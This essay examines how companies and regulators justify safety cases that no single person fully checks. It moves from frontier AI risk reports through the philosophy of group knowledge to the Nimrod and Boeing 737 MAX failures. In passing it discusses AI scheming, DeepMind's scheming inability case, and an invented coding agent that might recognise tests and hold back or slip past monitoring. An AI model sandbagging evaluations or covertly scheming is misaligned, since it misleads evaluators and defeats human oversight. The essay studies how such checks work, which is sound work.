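# How organisations justify safety cases that no single person fully checks

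## What a safety case is and why one person cannot check it all

A safety case is a step-by-step argument, with evidence for each step, that a system is safe enough for a stated use in a stated setting. Companies write safety cases for nuclear plants, railways, aircraft and driverless cars, usually before a decision that is hard to reverse, such as whether to build a plant or start running it. Readers presume that the system is unsafe until the argument persuades them otherwise, so the burden of proof is on the company that wants to go ahead.

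Developers of frontier AI models, the most capable general-purpose models of their day, have started to write safety cases. The evidence comes from many teams inside the company, the critics have different expertise, and the people who approve the document have read only part of it. Their approval might still be justified, depending on how the company has organised the work.

According to *Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024), a safety case differs from other safety paperwork because it must conclude with a claim about outcomes, namely that the risk is acceptably low. Its writers must also explain why the kind of tests they ran, and the results, support that claim. Statements such as "We tested the system with the best available methods" or "the design follows the standard" describe only a process or a product. In an illustrative sketch, Buhl and colleagues define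 acceptable risk as a chance of less than one in ten million per year of an event that kills a thousand people or more.

### How safety cases came to AI

Companies in energy, petrochemicals and transport used to show that a design was safe by showing that it followed detailed rules. After a series of accidents between the 1960s and the 1980s, critics objected that these rules gave companies little reason to examine the dangers of their own plant as a whole. Safety cases were the alternative, and regulators of nuclear sites, petrochemical installations and railways now commonly have to approve one before granting a licence.

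Safety cases are widely used, and most practitioners think they work, but Buhl and colleagues concede that there is little empirical evidence that they do. Critics, including the safety engineer Nancy Leveson, have argued that safety cases create false assurance because an adequate one is very hard to write and to review.

Interest in AI safety cases picked up in 2024. AISI, the British government's AI institute, planned a series of projects to sketch safety cases for models more advanced than any that existed then. It noted that Anthropic and Google DeepMind had each included something similar in their plans for highly capable models. Buhl and colleagues argued that developers should explain why their systems are safe, because they know far more about those systems than regulators do and the technology changes too fast for regulators' specific rules to stay adequate.

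In *How can safety cases be used to help with frontier AI safety?*, a post for AISI, Buhl, Hilton and colleagues wrote that "we can't yet write full and correct safety cases", because they did not know how to write robust arguments that frontier systems are safe. They also did not know how to word the top-level claim or put a number on their confidence. The post dates from before February 2025, when the AI Safety Institute became the AI Security Institute, but the sentence was still on the institute's website in September 2026.

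OpenAI took a similar position on 28 September 2026, when it wrote in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* that structured safety documentation "should be required" before a developer continues any frontier run of reinforcement learning, the stage of training in which a model attempts tasks and receives rewards for success. It called full safety cases "an aspirational north star". The guidelines applied only to that stage of training, as The Indian Express pointed out in *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*, and did not cover the use of a finished model inside or outside the company. By 18 November OpenAI was describing safety cases as a process it had already introduced. In *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), it also committed to a safety review before each new stage, including the stage at which its own employees start to use a model for practical work.

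Anthropic publishes risk reports assessing the dangers from its models, and these resemble safety cases in form. Its August *Risk Report* (2026) has numbered claims and sub-claims, including one that the company's own list of threats is sufficient. At the end of November its chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed a law requiring every frontier developer to assess such risks before training a new model or using it internally, according to Mathur, in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January*. Such documents are arriving quickly, but the method behind them is young. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) still describes the whole debate about safety cases for frontier AI as "nascent".

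### The parts of the argument

In an invented example, a developer has trained a new coding agent, an AI model that writes, changes and runs software with little supervision, and wants its own engineers to use it. The safety case as a whole has to establish that the engineers can use the agent for three months without severe harm. This statement is called the *top-level claim*.

Almost every term in a safety case's main claim needs a precise definition. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026) describes how six outside reviewers examined a published safety case for Google DeepMind's model Gemini 2.5 Pro. DeepMind claimed that the model lacked the ability to cause severe harm by scheming, which means covertly pursuing aims its developer did not intend. The reviewers could not find a definition of severe harm, so they had to choose their own threshold: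 losses above $1 billion, 100 to 1,000 deaths, or thousands of casualties from a single incident. They also could not tell whether "the model" meant the language model alone or included its tools, memory and guardrails, or whether "internal deployment" meant a few research teams or all of Google, which has roughly 185,000 employees.

Suppose the coding agent's developer has already adopted the reviewers' threshold, named the engineering teams that may use the agent, listed the tools the agent can reach and set an end date. Five teams then each supply one *premise*, a lower claim that the top-level claim depends on.

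| Premise | Team | Evidence it offers | A doubt that would break the premise |
|---|---|---|---|
| The list of hazards is complete enough | Threat modelling | Workshops, past incidents, expert interviews | Nobody considered a faulty update that reaches customers |
| The tests bring out the model's real abilities | Capability testing | Scores on hard tasks, with good tools and prompts | The model recognises the tests and holds back |
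| The model tested is the model used | Release engineering | Version records | Someone trained the model further after the tests |
| Monitoring catches dangerous actions in time | Monitoring | Trials with planted attacks | One internal tool sends no logs |
| Incident response works | Security operations | Drills | Nobody on the weekend shift can switch the agent off |

The last column lists *defeaters*, which are specific doubts that, if true, would invalidate a premise, a piece of evidence or a step of reasoning. A general worry that AI is unpredictable does not count, because it is too vague for anyone to check.

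Somebody must also state why these five premises together are enough for the top-level claim. That stated reason is the *side warrant*. Here it might read as follows. The hazard list covers every serious route to harm. The tests show that the agent is too weak to take some of those routes, and the results hold for the version the engineers run. On the remaining routes, monitoring detects the agent's actions and the response team stops them before the damage becomes severe. No team is responsible for this reasoning, and it can fail even when every team has done its job. Suppose monitoring raises an alert within ten minutes and the response team needs another thirty, but an agent with the right permissions can do the damage in twenty. The top-level claim is then false, even though both teams have met their own targets.

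DeepMind's safety case is open to a fairly strong objection. DeepMind argued that an AI needs both the stealth of the most skilled humans and an awareness of its own situation to cause severe harm, and that Gemini 2.5 Pro lacked at least one of these. The argument depends on the first claim, which DeepMind supported partly by saying that people under ordinary company oversight cannot cause severe harm. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* offers two accidents as counterexamples. In July 2024, a faulty update from the security firm CrowdStrike crashed 8.5 million Windows machines. In August 2012, a bad code deployment at the trading firm Knight Capital sent more than four million orders to the market in 45 minutes and lost over $460 million. Nobody at either company was hiding anything. Knight's loss falls short of the paper's own billion-dollar threshold,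 but the CrowdStrike outage cost an estimated $2 billion or more in the UK alone, which is enough to contradict DeepMind's claim about people under ordinary oversight.

### Who does what

A safety case involves four main roles. An *evidence producer* runs a test or an analysis. An *author* assembles the results into an argument. A *reviewer* looks for flaws in the argument and reports them. An *approver* has the authority to accept or refuse the case, and so to allow or stop the activity.

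Buhl and colleagues use a simpler chain in which the developer produces the case, someone reviews it, and a decision-maker receives it. For a large company it helps to split the producer into a tester and an author, because the people who run a test often don't write the argument around it. A test engineer may know that a tenth of the runs crashed and that her team left them out of the average. The author gets the average, the reviewer gets the author's paragraph about it, and the approver may get a sentence in a summary. One person can hold two of these roles (some regulators both review a case and decide on it), but at a large developer nobody holds all four for every premise.

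### Three limits on a single checker

Even a very able person would struggle to check a whole safety case, if only because there is so much material. Anthropic's August 2026 report runs to 186 pages, and a new edition comes out every three to six months, according to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic details unreleased Model 2, new alignment concerns* (2026). Its section on misalignment alone rests on eight numbered claims, two of which split into four sub-claims each. The report also summarises a further body of test transcripts, code and logs. Six reviewers each spent about a day a week for three months on DeepMind's published case, or about four person-months in total, and worked out only four routes to harm and three counter-arguments in detail. One full-time reviewer would have needed about four months for the same work, by which time the coding agent's three-month approval would have expired.

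Even with more time, one person would lack some of the expertise needed to check a safety case. AISI expected AI safety cases to combine experiments, conceptual and mathematical arguments, the failed attempts of a motivated red team (people who attack a system to find its weaknesses), and evidence about the company itself. Checking this material can require unexpected skills, such as knowledge of survey design. Anthropic's February 2026 risk report included a section on whether its models could automate AI research, and part of the evidence was a survey about how people used the model. METR, an independent organisation that measures what AI models can do, objected to the sample size, the framing and the coarseness of the questions in its *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*. An expert on neural networks with no training in survey methods could have missed these problems.

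A reviewer may also lack access to the evidence. The DeepMind reviewers never saw the hazard analyses and safety requirements that would normally support a safety case, and did not know whether such documents existed. Largely for this reason, *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) argues for outside auditors with deep, secure access to non-public information. Access is also uneven inside companies, often deliberately. Anthropic cut passages from the public version of its February 2026 sabotage risk report and kept the full text for technical staff and some outside reviewers. Mathur reports that it has also moved its most sensitive models onto highly restricted computing clusters to make theft harder. When OpenAI signed agreements with four outside assessors in November 2026, it said it gave each one access based on what its evaluation needed, according to a statement quoted by thezvi in *OpenAI Somewhat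 Embeds Good Evaluators*.

A company can ease some of these limits by hiring more reviewers, giving them more time and widening their access. But it cannot sensibly give one person access to everything, because an account that can open every model, log and security system is itself a security risk that the threat-modelling team should consider.

### Safe, justified, and able to show it

When people argue about safety cases, they often conflate three questions: whether the system is safe, whether the organisation is justified in believing it is, and whether anyone can show that this justification exists.

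Suppose the engineers use the coding agent for three months and nothing bad happens. Afterwards the monitoring team discovers that it never received any logs from one internal tool. The top-level claim was true, but the company had bad grounds for it and was partly lucky.

Something similar happened at Anthropic. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that contractors held those chats with the company's models while the filters against biological-weapons content were off. Anthropic had meanwhile published a rating of "very low" for the risk in question. The gap lasted eleven months before Anthropic noticed it, and the corrected rating was still no higher than "low", according to ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026). The people who signed the earlier rating did not know that one of its premises was false.

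Justification can also weaken without anyone learning anything new about the danger. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) reported that Anthropic was less confident in its August assessment of Model 2, an unreleased model, than in earlier assessments, because its most concrete tests no longer registered increases in ability. The second premise of the coding-agent case would fail in the same way if the model kept improving while its scores stayed flat.

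METR distinguished between safety and justification when it reviewed the February report. It did not think that what Anthropic had shown adequately supported the report's conclusion, which is different from finding the conclusion wrong. Anthropic's staff may have had better reasons than the ones they wrote down, but an outsider cannot credit them for those.

A company can also have sound evidence for its claim but be unable to publish it because the details would help an attacker. It can do careful work on all five premises and still be wrong, since evidence short of proof sometimes misleads. Or it can produce a long, well-organised document with very little evidence behind it, and critics of safety cases have complained for years about the false assurance this gives. An approver who has read only the summary cannot tell such a document from a good one by rereading it. She has to rely on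 other people to check the case, and she needs reasons to think that they did.

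## How a group can be justified when no member has all the evidence

An approver who has read only a summary believes the top-level claim largely because other people vouch for the premises. Most scientists similarly rely on results they have never checked. Hardwig (1985) gives the best-known defence of such beliefs in *Epistemic Dependence*. In his example, person A has good evidence for a claim, while person B has none but has good reasons to think that A did the work needed to get it. Hardwig argues that B then has good reasons to believe the claim too. These reasons are odd because they support only the view that A knows what she is talking about. The case for the claim itself gets no stronger when B hears about A, and a chain of people relying on one another has to end with somebody who has examined the evidence.

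Hardwig thinks B can rationally rely on A's work even if B cannot repeat it, or even follow it. Otherwise most beliefs in a complex society would be irrational, and people would become less rational as their society learned more. Someone who insisted on working everything out for himself would have cruder and less reliable beliefs than someone who deferred to others.

B can still refuse to defer if A has a stake in the answer, is lying or is covering for colleagues. When experts disagree and B cannot rank them, Hardwig advises suspending belief if possible. An approver can do this more easily than most people, because the burden of proof is on the developer and an undecided approver can refuse approval.

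### The paper with 99 authors

Hardwig's main example is a three-and-a-half-page physics paper from 1983 with 99 authors. It reported how often high-energy light produces charmed particles, which are rare and short-lived. William Bugg, one of the authors, told Hardwig that making and improving the equipment took about 50 person-years, and collecting the data took perhaps another 50. The physicists then split into five regional groups, looked through more than two million pictures, measured 300,000 interesting events and found 47 that involved charm. One regional group spent about 60 person-years on a third of the data. Many of the authors would not have known how the team had arrived at a given number in the paper. Even if one physicist could have lived long enough to do all the work alone, there would have been no point, because Bugg expected another group to find a considerably better technique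 within three years.

Hardwig reduces this kind of work to a chain of five people, which fits the coding agent from the previous section quite well. A ran the trials with planted attacks and knows the results. B ran the drills and knows how fast the response team is. C relies on A's results to work out how soon monitoring raises an alert. D, who writes the safety case, relies on B and C and reasons that the alert and the response are together fast enough. E, the approver, knows only that D has reached this conclusion. D's reasoning is the side warrant, and no one else in the chain has examined it.

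Perhaps D and E can know, by relying on what the others in the chain know, that the company can stop the agent in time. If so, a person can know something without having the evidence for it, and perhaps without fully understanding it. Another possibility is that the five of them know it together, so that D can say "we know" but not "I know". On this view, knowledge still requires having the evidence, but the knower isn't always an individual. This is awkward for a company, because a particular person has to sign the approval, and she still has to rely on the others.

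The remaining answer is that nobody knows a result when no single person has all the evidence for it. Hardwig allows that a bold philosopher could accept this, but it would mean that much of modern science is not knowledge. If justification also required one person to have all the evidence, nobody could justifiably approve an airliner.

The first answer is the most useful for safety cases because it requires the approver to defend her reasons for trusting people. In *The Role of Trust in Knowledge* (1991), Hardwig set out what such reasons have to cover. The person she relies on must be truthful, competent, conscientious and a fair judge of the limits of their own knowledge. An honest and skilled tester who overrates her tests will mislead an approver without meaning to. Hardwig did not think that better institutions could remove the need to trust people's characters. Scientists rarely check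 work by repeating an experiment unless the experiment is important and "something seems fishy about it".

### When a company's belief is justified

If a company can know things as a group, there has to be some standard for when its beliefs are justified. The simplest standard is that the company is justified if most of the people involved are, but their reasons may conflict. Suppose two teams think an agent is safe, the testers because it has no network access and the monitoring team because the logs record everything it does on the network. At least one team is wrong about the system. Majority votes on the premises can also contradict a majority vote on the conclusion, a problem called the discursive dilemma.

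Another approach is *joint acceptance*. A group believes something when its members agree to treat it as the group's view, and the belief is justified when they have also accepted good enough reasons for it. This is close to how committees work, since a board can adopt a position that few of its members hold in private. Suppose the leaders of the coding agent's five teams meet and accept each other's reports and the side warrant that connects them. If the reports are good, the company's belief is justified, even though nobody at the meeting has seen all the evidence.

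Now suppose one monitoring engineer knows that an internal tool sends no logs. She emailed her manager about it, and the committee decided the matter was out of scope. Her email is not among the reasons the committee accepted, so on this account it does not count against the company, which still passes.

The philosopher Jennifer Lackey thinks this gives groups far too much control over their own justification. In *What Is Justified Group Belief?* (2016) and *The Epistemology of Groups* (2021), she objects that a group could make a belief justified just by declining to accept inconvenient evidence. She also objects that if a company believes whatever its leaders have agreed to accept, then leaders who agree on a false public line have made the company believe it, and the company is no longer lying. The 2021 book's reviewer for Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews found this second objection compelling.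 The Philosophers' Magazine's *When do groups know* uses the example of BP, which said the dispersants used to clean up its oil spill were safe. If that was a lie, BP must have believed they were unsafe, whatever its official position.

Lackey's own account has two conditions. First, a significant share of the group's operative members (roughly, those whose judgement settles the group's view) must justifiably believe the claim, and their combined grounds must be coherent. Second, if all the group's members shared their relevant evidence and deliberated about it rationally, as their individual and collective duties require, they would not uncover anything that left the claim insufficiently probable.

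The committee fails the second condition. With full disclosure, everyone would see the engineer's email and have to admit that monitoring cannot catch what it does not record, even though she is junior and only she knows. Deliberation could also have resolved her doubt. If a release engineer had shown that the agent cannot reach that tool, the justification would have stood. The reference to duties also means that a monitoring team that should have checked its log coverage, but never did, cannot excuse itself by saying it had no evidence of a gap.

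Defenders of joint acceptance could add a rule that a group is responsible for any evidence others may fairly expect it to consider. That rule would also cover the ignored email, but only by counting evidence the group never accepted, which concedes most of Lackey's point.

Lackey's account has its own trouble with the five premises. It requires a good share of the decision-makers to believe the top-level claim justifiably, yet none of them has examined more than one or two premises. They can meet this condition only if it is legitimate to believe things on other people's word, so the account needs something like Hardwig's argument. The disclosure condition is also hypothetical. Nobody can observe what full disclosure would have revealed, and time, expertise and security constraints prevent a large company from carrying it out. The company can, however, work out who is likely to have serious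 doubts and make sure the committee hears them.

### A proof that nobody has read

The classification of the finite simple groups is a well-documented exception to the common idea that one person can check a mathematical proof from beginning to end. In mathematics, a group is a set with an operation that combines any two of its members and obeys a few rules. For example, the positive and negative whole numbers, together with zero, form a group under addition. Finite simple groups are the building blocks of all finite groups, much as prime numbers are the building blocks of whole numbers. According to the classification theorem, every finite simple group belongs to one of three broad types or is one of 26 "sporadic" groups.

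More than 100 mathematicians worked for over 30 years on the proof of the classification of finite simple groups. Steingart (2012), in *A Group Theory of Group Theory*, estimates that the proof fills 300 to 500 articles and 5,000 to 10,000 journal pages. No individual has read all of it. Daniel Gorenstein, who proposed a 16-step plan in 1971, came closest to managing the project, but even he could not follow every part.

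Habgood-Coote and Tanswell, in *Group Knowledge and Mathematical Collaboration*, describe how experts accepted mathematical results they had not fully checked. When Paul Fong reviewed a 260-page paper from 1970, he admitted that he had neither read nor followed all the details. Gorenstein made a similar admission about a paper by John Walter, and later said that the referee had not been able to follow it either. The experts accepted such results partly because they knew and trusted the people who wrote them. They also knew that the papers were full of mistakes, but they called these "local errors", meaning that an expert could fix them with known methods and the result would stand.

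When asked about a serious error or a missed group, mathematicians usually answered that so many people had approached the subject from so many directions that somebody would have noticed. Not everyone was so sure. When a colleague asked John Thompson, a leading contributor, to imagine that St Peter would let him into heaven only if he found a group that the classification had missed, Thompson said he would have no chance.

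Habgood-Coote and Tanswell use conditions from the philosopher Sanford Goldberg to analyse the argument that somebody would have noticed a problem. Silence is good evidence only if some source would report a problem, is reliable on the subject and has had enough time to find it. The listener must also be able to receive the report.

At least one of these conditions failed for the *quasithin* groups, a difficult class among the last to be dealt with. Geoff Mason announced around 1980 that he had classified them, and Gorenstein declared the whole proof complete as of February 1981. Mason never published his work. He gave a large manuscript to a few people, slowly and section by section, and Aschbacher (1998) explains in *Quasithin Groups* that this is why they realised only years later that it was incomplete. Aschbacher had written a continuation that assumed Mason's results. He had read the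 manuscript only superficially, but thought that steps were missing even from the part it covered. By then Mason was working on something else and had no interest in finishing it.

Aschbacher and Stephen Smith closed the gap in 2004 with two volumes that run to 1,200 pages. They found no new groups in this class, according to *The Classification*, a web history of the project. The list had been right, although its proof had lacked a very large piece for more than twenty years. In an article excerpted in MacTutor's *Classification of the Finite Simple Groups*, Aschbacher writes that mathematicians had meanwhile used the theorem to help settle nearly every major problem about finite groups that was open before 1980.

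Habgood-Coote and Tanswell distinguish between knowing that the theorem is true and knowing its proof. An individual can know that it is true by taking the specialists' word for it, just as readers of a journal can know that the Higgs boson exists by relying on CERN. Only the community of group theorists knows the proof, and that knowledge is divided among its members. Each contributor understands his or her own part, and a few people understand how the parts connect. Habgood-Coote and Tanswell think that experts in 1980 may have been justified in believing that the proof had no serious errors, but could not have known this, because it had one, the quasithin gap. They take no position on whether anybody knows it now. They think that the mathematician Kevin Buzzard is entitled to his doubts about the proof, which still seems to rely on papers that cite other papers that never appeared.

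Knowledge divided among many people can also be lost. As the original contributors retire or die, there may be nobody left who can fix errors in their parts of the proof. In the early 1980s, Gorenstein and two colleagues therefore began writing out the whole proof in one place. In *The Classification of Finite Simple Groups* (2018), Solomon expected this to take twelve volumes and hoped to finish by 2023. A company can lose this kind of knowledge much faster, for example when the only engineer who understands a test resigns.

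Software may by now have checked the entire proof. *Moonshine Conjecture Formalized* (2026) lists the classification among the proofs that people have translated into Lean, a language in which a program verifies every step. But *A Lean formalisation of the disproof of Ramaekers's conjecture* (2026), from the month before, lists only the Feit-Thompson theorem (an early part of the proof) and related foundational results. Even if the whole proof has been translated, people still have to confirm that the definitions given to the program are the intended ones. The coding agent's developer would not have twenty years to repair a gap in its safety case, and no program could verify every step of that case, because it depends on facts about tests, machines and staff.

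### Choosing between experts

Approvers often have to choose between people who disagree. Suppose the head of capability testing is confident that the coding agent's scores reflect its real abilities, but a researcher on another team thinks the agent recognised the tests and held back. The approver cannot settle this by reading transcripts. Hardwig thought that a layperson could expose only the more obvious frauds and would otherwise have to ask other experts. Alvin Goldman was somewhat more hopeful. In *Experts: Which Ones Should You Trust?* (2001), he described five kinds of evidence a non-expert can use.

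The approver can start by listening to the head of testing and the researcher argue. She can't judge the technical points, but she can notice whether the head of testing answers the researcher's objection or keeps changing the subject. The weakness of this test is that some people are better at debating than others.

She can also find out which side other experts take. Goldman warned that additional experts add no evidence if they would have agreed with their leader whatever the truth was. Ten testers who all rely on the same score sheet provide little more evidence than one. It may be better to ask outsiders to judge the two experts by their qualifications and earlier work.

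The approver can also consider each person's interests. The head of testing may get a bonus if the agent launches on time, and the researcher may have built a career on warning about this problem. Either could still be right, but knowing their interests helps the approver decide whose unsupported claims to discount. This test works less well inside a single company, where nearly everyone benefits from the launch.

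Goldman thought that track records might be the best evidence. A layperson who cannot check an astronomer's calculations can still see whether an eclipse happens on the predicted day. The approver could similarly ask both experts to predict in writing the result of a new test, such as one where the developer first trains a copy of the model to do its best on the tasks. If the scores jump, the researcher's warning deserves much more weight. Track records are thinnest for severe harm, where they matter most, because such harm is rare. A team that has correctly predicted fifty small failures may still be wrong about a large one.

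### Who can answer for the whole

Goldman's tests help an approver decide whom to trust on a single premise, but another problem remains even if everyone is trustworthy. *Accountability and Values in Radically Collaborative Research* (Winsberg, Huebner and Kukla, 2014) argued that when research is divided among very many people, there may be nobody who can answer for the result.

The difficulty comes largely from judgement calls. Researchers constantly decide which data to throw out, how sensitive to make a detector and when to stop looking. Each choice makes one kind of mistake less likely and another more likely, so researchers choose partly according to which mistake they would rather avoid. In the coding-agent case, a tester might leave out the runs that crashed because they look like noise. The monitoring team might raise its alarm threshold because engineers complained about false alarms,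 and the threat modellers might drop a scenario that seems far-fetched. They could all defend their choices, but each one makes the agent look a little safer. The company ends up leaning towards optimism without anyone having decided that it should or being able to say by how much.

No single person can vouch for the whole safety argument, and this is a problem even before any harm occurs. It differs from the problem of many hands, which is about whom to blame for harm that many people helped to cause.

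The 99 physicists got a good measurement, and the mathematicians' classification seems to be correct, but neither group relied on dividing the work alone. As a partial substitute for a single responsible person, a few of the physicists who knew the data best wrote a draft, and then the team met to argue about the analysis. The mathematicians had decades to find and fix mistakes.

Winsberg, Huebner and Kukla proposed that a collaboration needs a model of how it works, including how its members' interests and values affect the result. A company could approximate this by recording the main judgement calls and rerunning the analysis with stricter ones. It could also settle those choices before testing begins, although the testers would then have less freedom to respond to anything unexpected.

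A company can also make one person responsible for how the parts fit together. She would still rely on the teams for their premises, so she would not have to check everything herself, which no one person can do. Her job would be to understand the side warrant and to know which judgement calls could overturn it. This works only if she has enough time and the authority to send a team's work back. The objection is a good reason to reject a divided safety case in which nobody has this job, but it does not show that a company can never justify a divided safety case.

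### When reliance is reasonable

These arguments support five conditions under which an approver can reasonably rely on work she has not checked.

| Condition | What the approver can ask for | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|
| The people who supply the premises are competent | Their past predictions, compared with what happened | A skilled team overrates its own tests |
| They are honest | What they gain from approval, and which results they left out | A manager leaves out a bad result to protect the launch |
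| Errors have a real chance of being found | Who examined each premise, for how long, and what they found | Everyone assumes that someone else has read the manuscript |
| Doubts can reach the decision | A list of open doubts, including those that managers dismissed | The committee rules an engineer's email out of scope |
| Someone is responsible for how the parts fit | A named person who can explain and defend the side warrant | Two teams meet their targets and the combined response is still too slow |

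How strictly to apply them depends on how much harm a mistake would do. An approver can accept weaker evidence of competence for an agent that drafts meeting notes than for one that can change the company's software.

Meeting one condition well does not make up for failing another completely. Honest and competent teams will still miss errors if nobody has time to look for them, and a careful reviewer is of little use if her manager can suppress what she finds. If the approver hears no doubts about a case as large as the coding agent's, she should find out whether anyone was looking for errors, and whether they could have reached her, before she takes the lack of doubts as a good sign.

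## How divided checking failed on the Nimrod and the Boeing 737 MAX

On 2 September 2006, a Royal Air Force patrol aircraft, Nimrod XV230, caught fire over Afghanistan soon after refuelling in mid-air. It exploded, killing all 14 people on board. Three organisations had finished a safety case for the Nimrod fleet about eighteen months earlier. The lawyer Charles Haddon-Cave led an independent review of the wider causes. He concluded in *The Nimrod Review* (2009) that proper care over the safety case would have revealed the fire risk and prevented the loss.

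Two Boeing 737 MAX airliners crashed within five months in 2018 and 2019, killing 346 people. Boeing and the American regulator had also divided the checking between them.

### The Nimrod safety case

A duct in the Nimrod's lower fuselage carried very hot air through a bay where fuel could collect. Haddon-Cave traced the danger to three design decisions. Hawker Siddeley fitted the duct in about 1969. British Aerospace connected an extra air-conditioning unit to it in about 1979 and added permanent equipment for mid-air refuelling in about 1989. He thought fuel had most probably overflowed during refuelling, entered the bay and touched the hot duct.

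BAE Systems, the successor to the Nimrod's manufacturers, carried out the first two phases of the safety case. The Ministry of Defence's Nimrod project team, the customer, carried out the third. QinetiQ, a defence technology company, was the independent adviser. The work took nearly four years and cost more than £400,000, according to the review, as quoted in the London Review of Books' *Normalisation of deviance*.

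BAE Systems left 40% of the hazards "Open" and 30% "Unclassified", according to Haddon-Cave's summary of the review. For many of the open hazards, its engineers had written only a vague recommendation that somebody should do further work. Hazard H73, a fire started by the duct, was both open and unclassified. At handover meetings in 2004, BAE Systems gave the impression that it had finished the job and deliberately did not disclose how much work remained.

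QinetiQ and the project team were poorly placed to check BAE Systems' work. QinetiQ had never clarified its role, and it sent an inadequately briefed representative to the critical meeting. It then signed off the work without reading any of BAE Systems' reports. The project team had put a relatively junior person in charge of the task and had not properly appointed an independent safety adviser to audit the result. It also signed without reading the reports carefully. In *Zen and the Art of Safety Case Maintenance in the Post-Nimrod World* (2017), a speech to nuclear engineers, Haddon-Cave said the sign-off took place during a PowerPoint session on a warm afternoon.

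The project team then reviewed the outstanding hazards itself and classed H73 as "Tolerable". Haddon-Cave called the basis for these decisions manifestly inadequate. BAE Systems accepted full responsibility for its own failings and apologised in its *Statement in response to Haddon-Cave Report into loss of Nimrod XV230* (2009).

The safety case also contained plain errors of fact, which the Military Aviation Authority's *Manual of Air System Safety Cases* now uses as a warning. According to the safety case, a system in the bay would detect and put out a fire, but the bay had no such system. The safety case also gave the chance of a leak from a fuel coupling as one in a million flying hours. The fleet had about 30 such leaks a year in 1988, and about one a fortnight by 2006. Maintenance crews at RAF Kinloss, the Nimrods' home base, could have corrected the estimate, but very few people there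 knew the safety case existed.

### The certification of the 737 MAX

The 737 MAX's engines differed in size and position from those of earlier 737s, so Boeing added MCAS, a flight-control function meant to make the new aircraft handle like the old ones (Federal Aviation Administration, *737 Technical Advisory Board Final Report*, 2022). MCAS could push the nose down without a command from the pilots. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the American aviation regulator, certified the first 737 MAX model in March 2017. In October 2018 a Lion Air 737 MAX crashed about twelve minutes after taking off from Jakarta, and in March 2019 an Ethiopian Airlines 737 MAX crashed about six minutes after leaving Addis Ababa. MCAS played a central role in both accidents.

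The FAA then asked a panel of experts from NASA and several countries' aviation authorities to examine how it had approved the system. The panel's report, the Joint Authorities Technical Review's *Boeing 737 MAX Flight Control System* (2019), found that Boeing's certification documents did not evaluate MCAS as "a complete and integrated function", according to Shepardson and Freed's *FAA failed to properly review 737 MAX jet anti-stall system* (2019). AviationPros' *International Regulator Report Slams Boeing, FAA Over 737 Max Design and Approval* reported that Boeing's technical description also lacked full details of when MCAS would activate and how far it could push the nose down, which anyone assessing the effects of an MCAS malfunction would have needed.

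In a second inquiry, staff of the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure concluded that Boeing had made faulty technical assumptions and that its managers had not been open about them (*The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX*, 2020). They called the FAA's oversight "grossly insufficient". Business Jet Traveler reported that one of the faulty assumptions concerned how quickly pilots would respond. The staff also found that Boeing had concealed the existence of MCAS from pilots, according to Airline Weekly's *737 MAX Accidents 'Horrific Culmination' of Boeing, FAA Missteps, House Says*.

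The committee's Republicans called this second report partisan. Staff of the Democratic majority wrote it, relying partly on whistleblowers. The finding that the FAA knew too little about MCAS is better supported, because the international panel also reached it. The claims about concealment and schedule pressure depend more heavily on the House investigation.

### Five failures

Divided checking can fail when a reviewer relies on a signature instead of examining the work. An independent adviser's signature normally gives an approver some reason for confidence because it suggests that a competent outsider has looked at the work, but QinetiQ's signature on the Nimrod safety case was no evidence of that. Hardwig's chain of reliance has to end with somebody who has examined the evidence, but on the Nimrod it ended with BAE Systems' own staff, who knew that they had not finished. Two more organisations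 signed but added hardly any checking. On the 737 MAX, according to the published findings, the FAA's main difficulty was instead that Boeing's documents left things out.

Divided checking can also fail when the people responsible for one part of a system do not learn of a change in another. The Nimrod's hot duct ran throughout flight to supply an air-conditioning unit that British Aerospace had added around 1979. Twenty-five years later, the safety case's hazard analysis still stated that the duct operated only while the engines were starting, which made it look much less dangerous than it was. On the 737 MAX, a change of engines altered the handling, which led Boeing to add software. Boeing gave the regulator an incomplete description of that software and did not tell the pilots about it. Engineers have methods for tracing a change to every claim that depends on it, but these work only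 if someone reports the change.

The third failure concerns a premise that nobody was responsible for checking. The Military Aviation Authority considers it at least as likely as not that no component of XV230 malfunctioned. The valve that probably released the fuel worked as designed, and so did the duct. The danger came from their positions, because fuel leaving the valve could run back along the fuselage and seep into the bay. Crews had already seen fuel re-enter the fuselage this way during refuelling. An engineer who carefully examined either the fuel system or the hot-air system could have missed the fire risk unless she was also responsible for checking how the two might interact.

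The 737 MAX had a similar gap over pilots' reactions. In commercial aviation, the manufacturer argues that the design is safe, the maintenance company that its maintenance is safe, and the airline that its flying is safe. The Military Aviation Authority thinks this division works because airliners operate in a stable and well-understood setting. But Boeing's argument depended on how quickly the airlines' pilots would respond to a system that the airlines had never heard of. The airlines therefore could not train their crews to deal with it, and did not know that Boeing was relying on the crews' response.

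A reviewer may also depend on the party under review. The Nimrod project team learned the state of the hazards from BAE Systems, which had a reason to describe the job as complete. The FAA relied on Boeing's documents. It also relied partly on Boeing's employees, because American law lets it authorise a manufacturer's engineers to check parts of a design on its behalf. The House investigators listed "conflicted representation" among their five main themes (JURIST, *House committee finds failings at Boeing and FAA in 737 MAX probe*, 2020).

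This kind of delegation makes sense because the manufacturer's engineers know the aircraft best and a regulator could not employ enough specialists to repeat their work. But the regulator needs to know where the risks are to decide which checks it can safely hand over. According to AINonline's *Review Panel Faults FAA, Boeing in Max Certification Report* (2019), the international panel concluded that the FAA knew too little about MCAS to properly assess Boeing's proposed certification work on it, and criticised the agency's "limited involvement". If the FAA did not understand what MCAS could do, it had little basis for deciding how closely to check it.

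Finally, people can settle on a conclusion before doing the analysis. Nearly everyone involved with the Nimrod assumed it was "safe anyway" because the fleet had flown for 30 years. They treated the safety case as a record of what they already knew, which helps explain why so few of them read it. They would also have been inclined to see an open hazard as unfinished paperwork.

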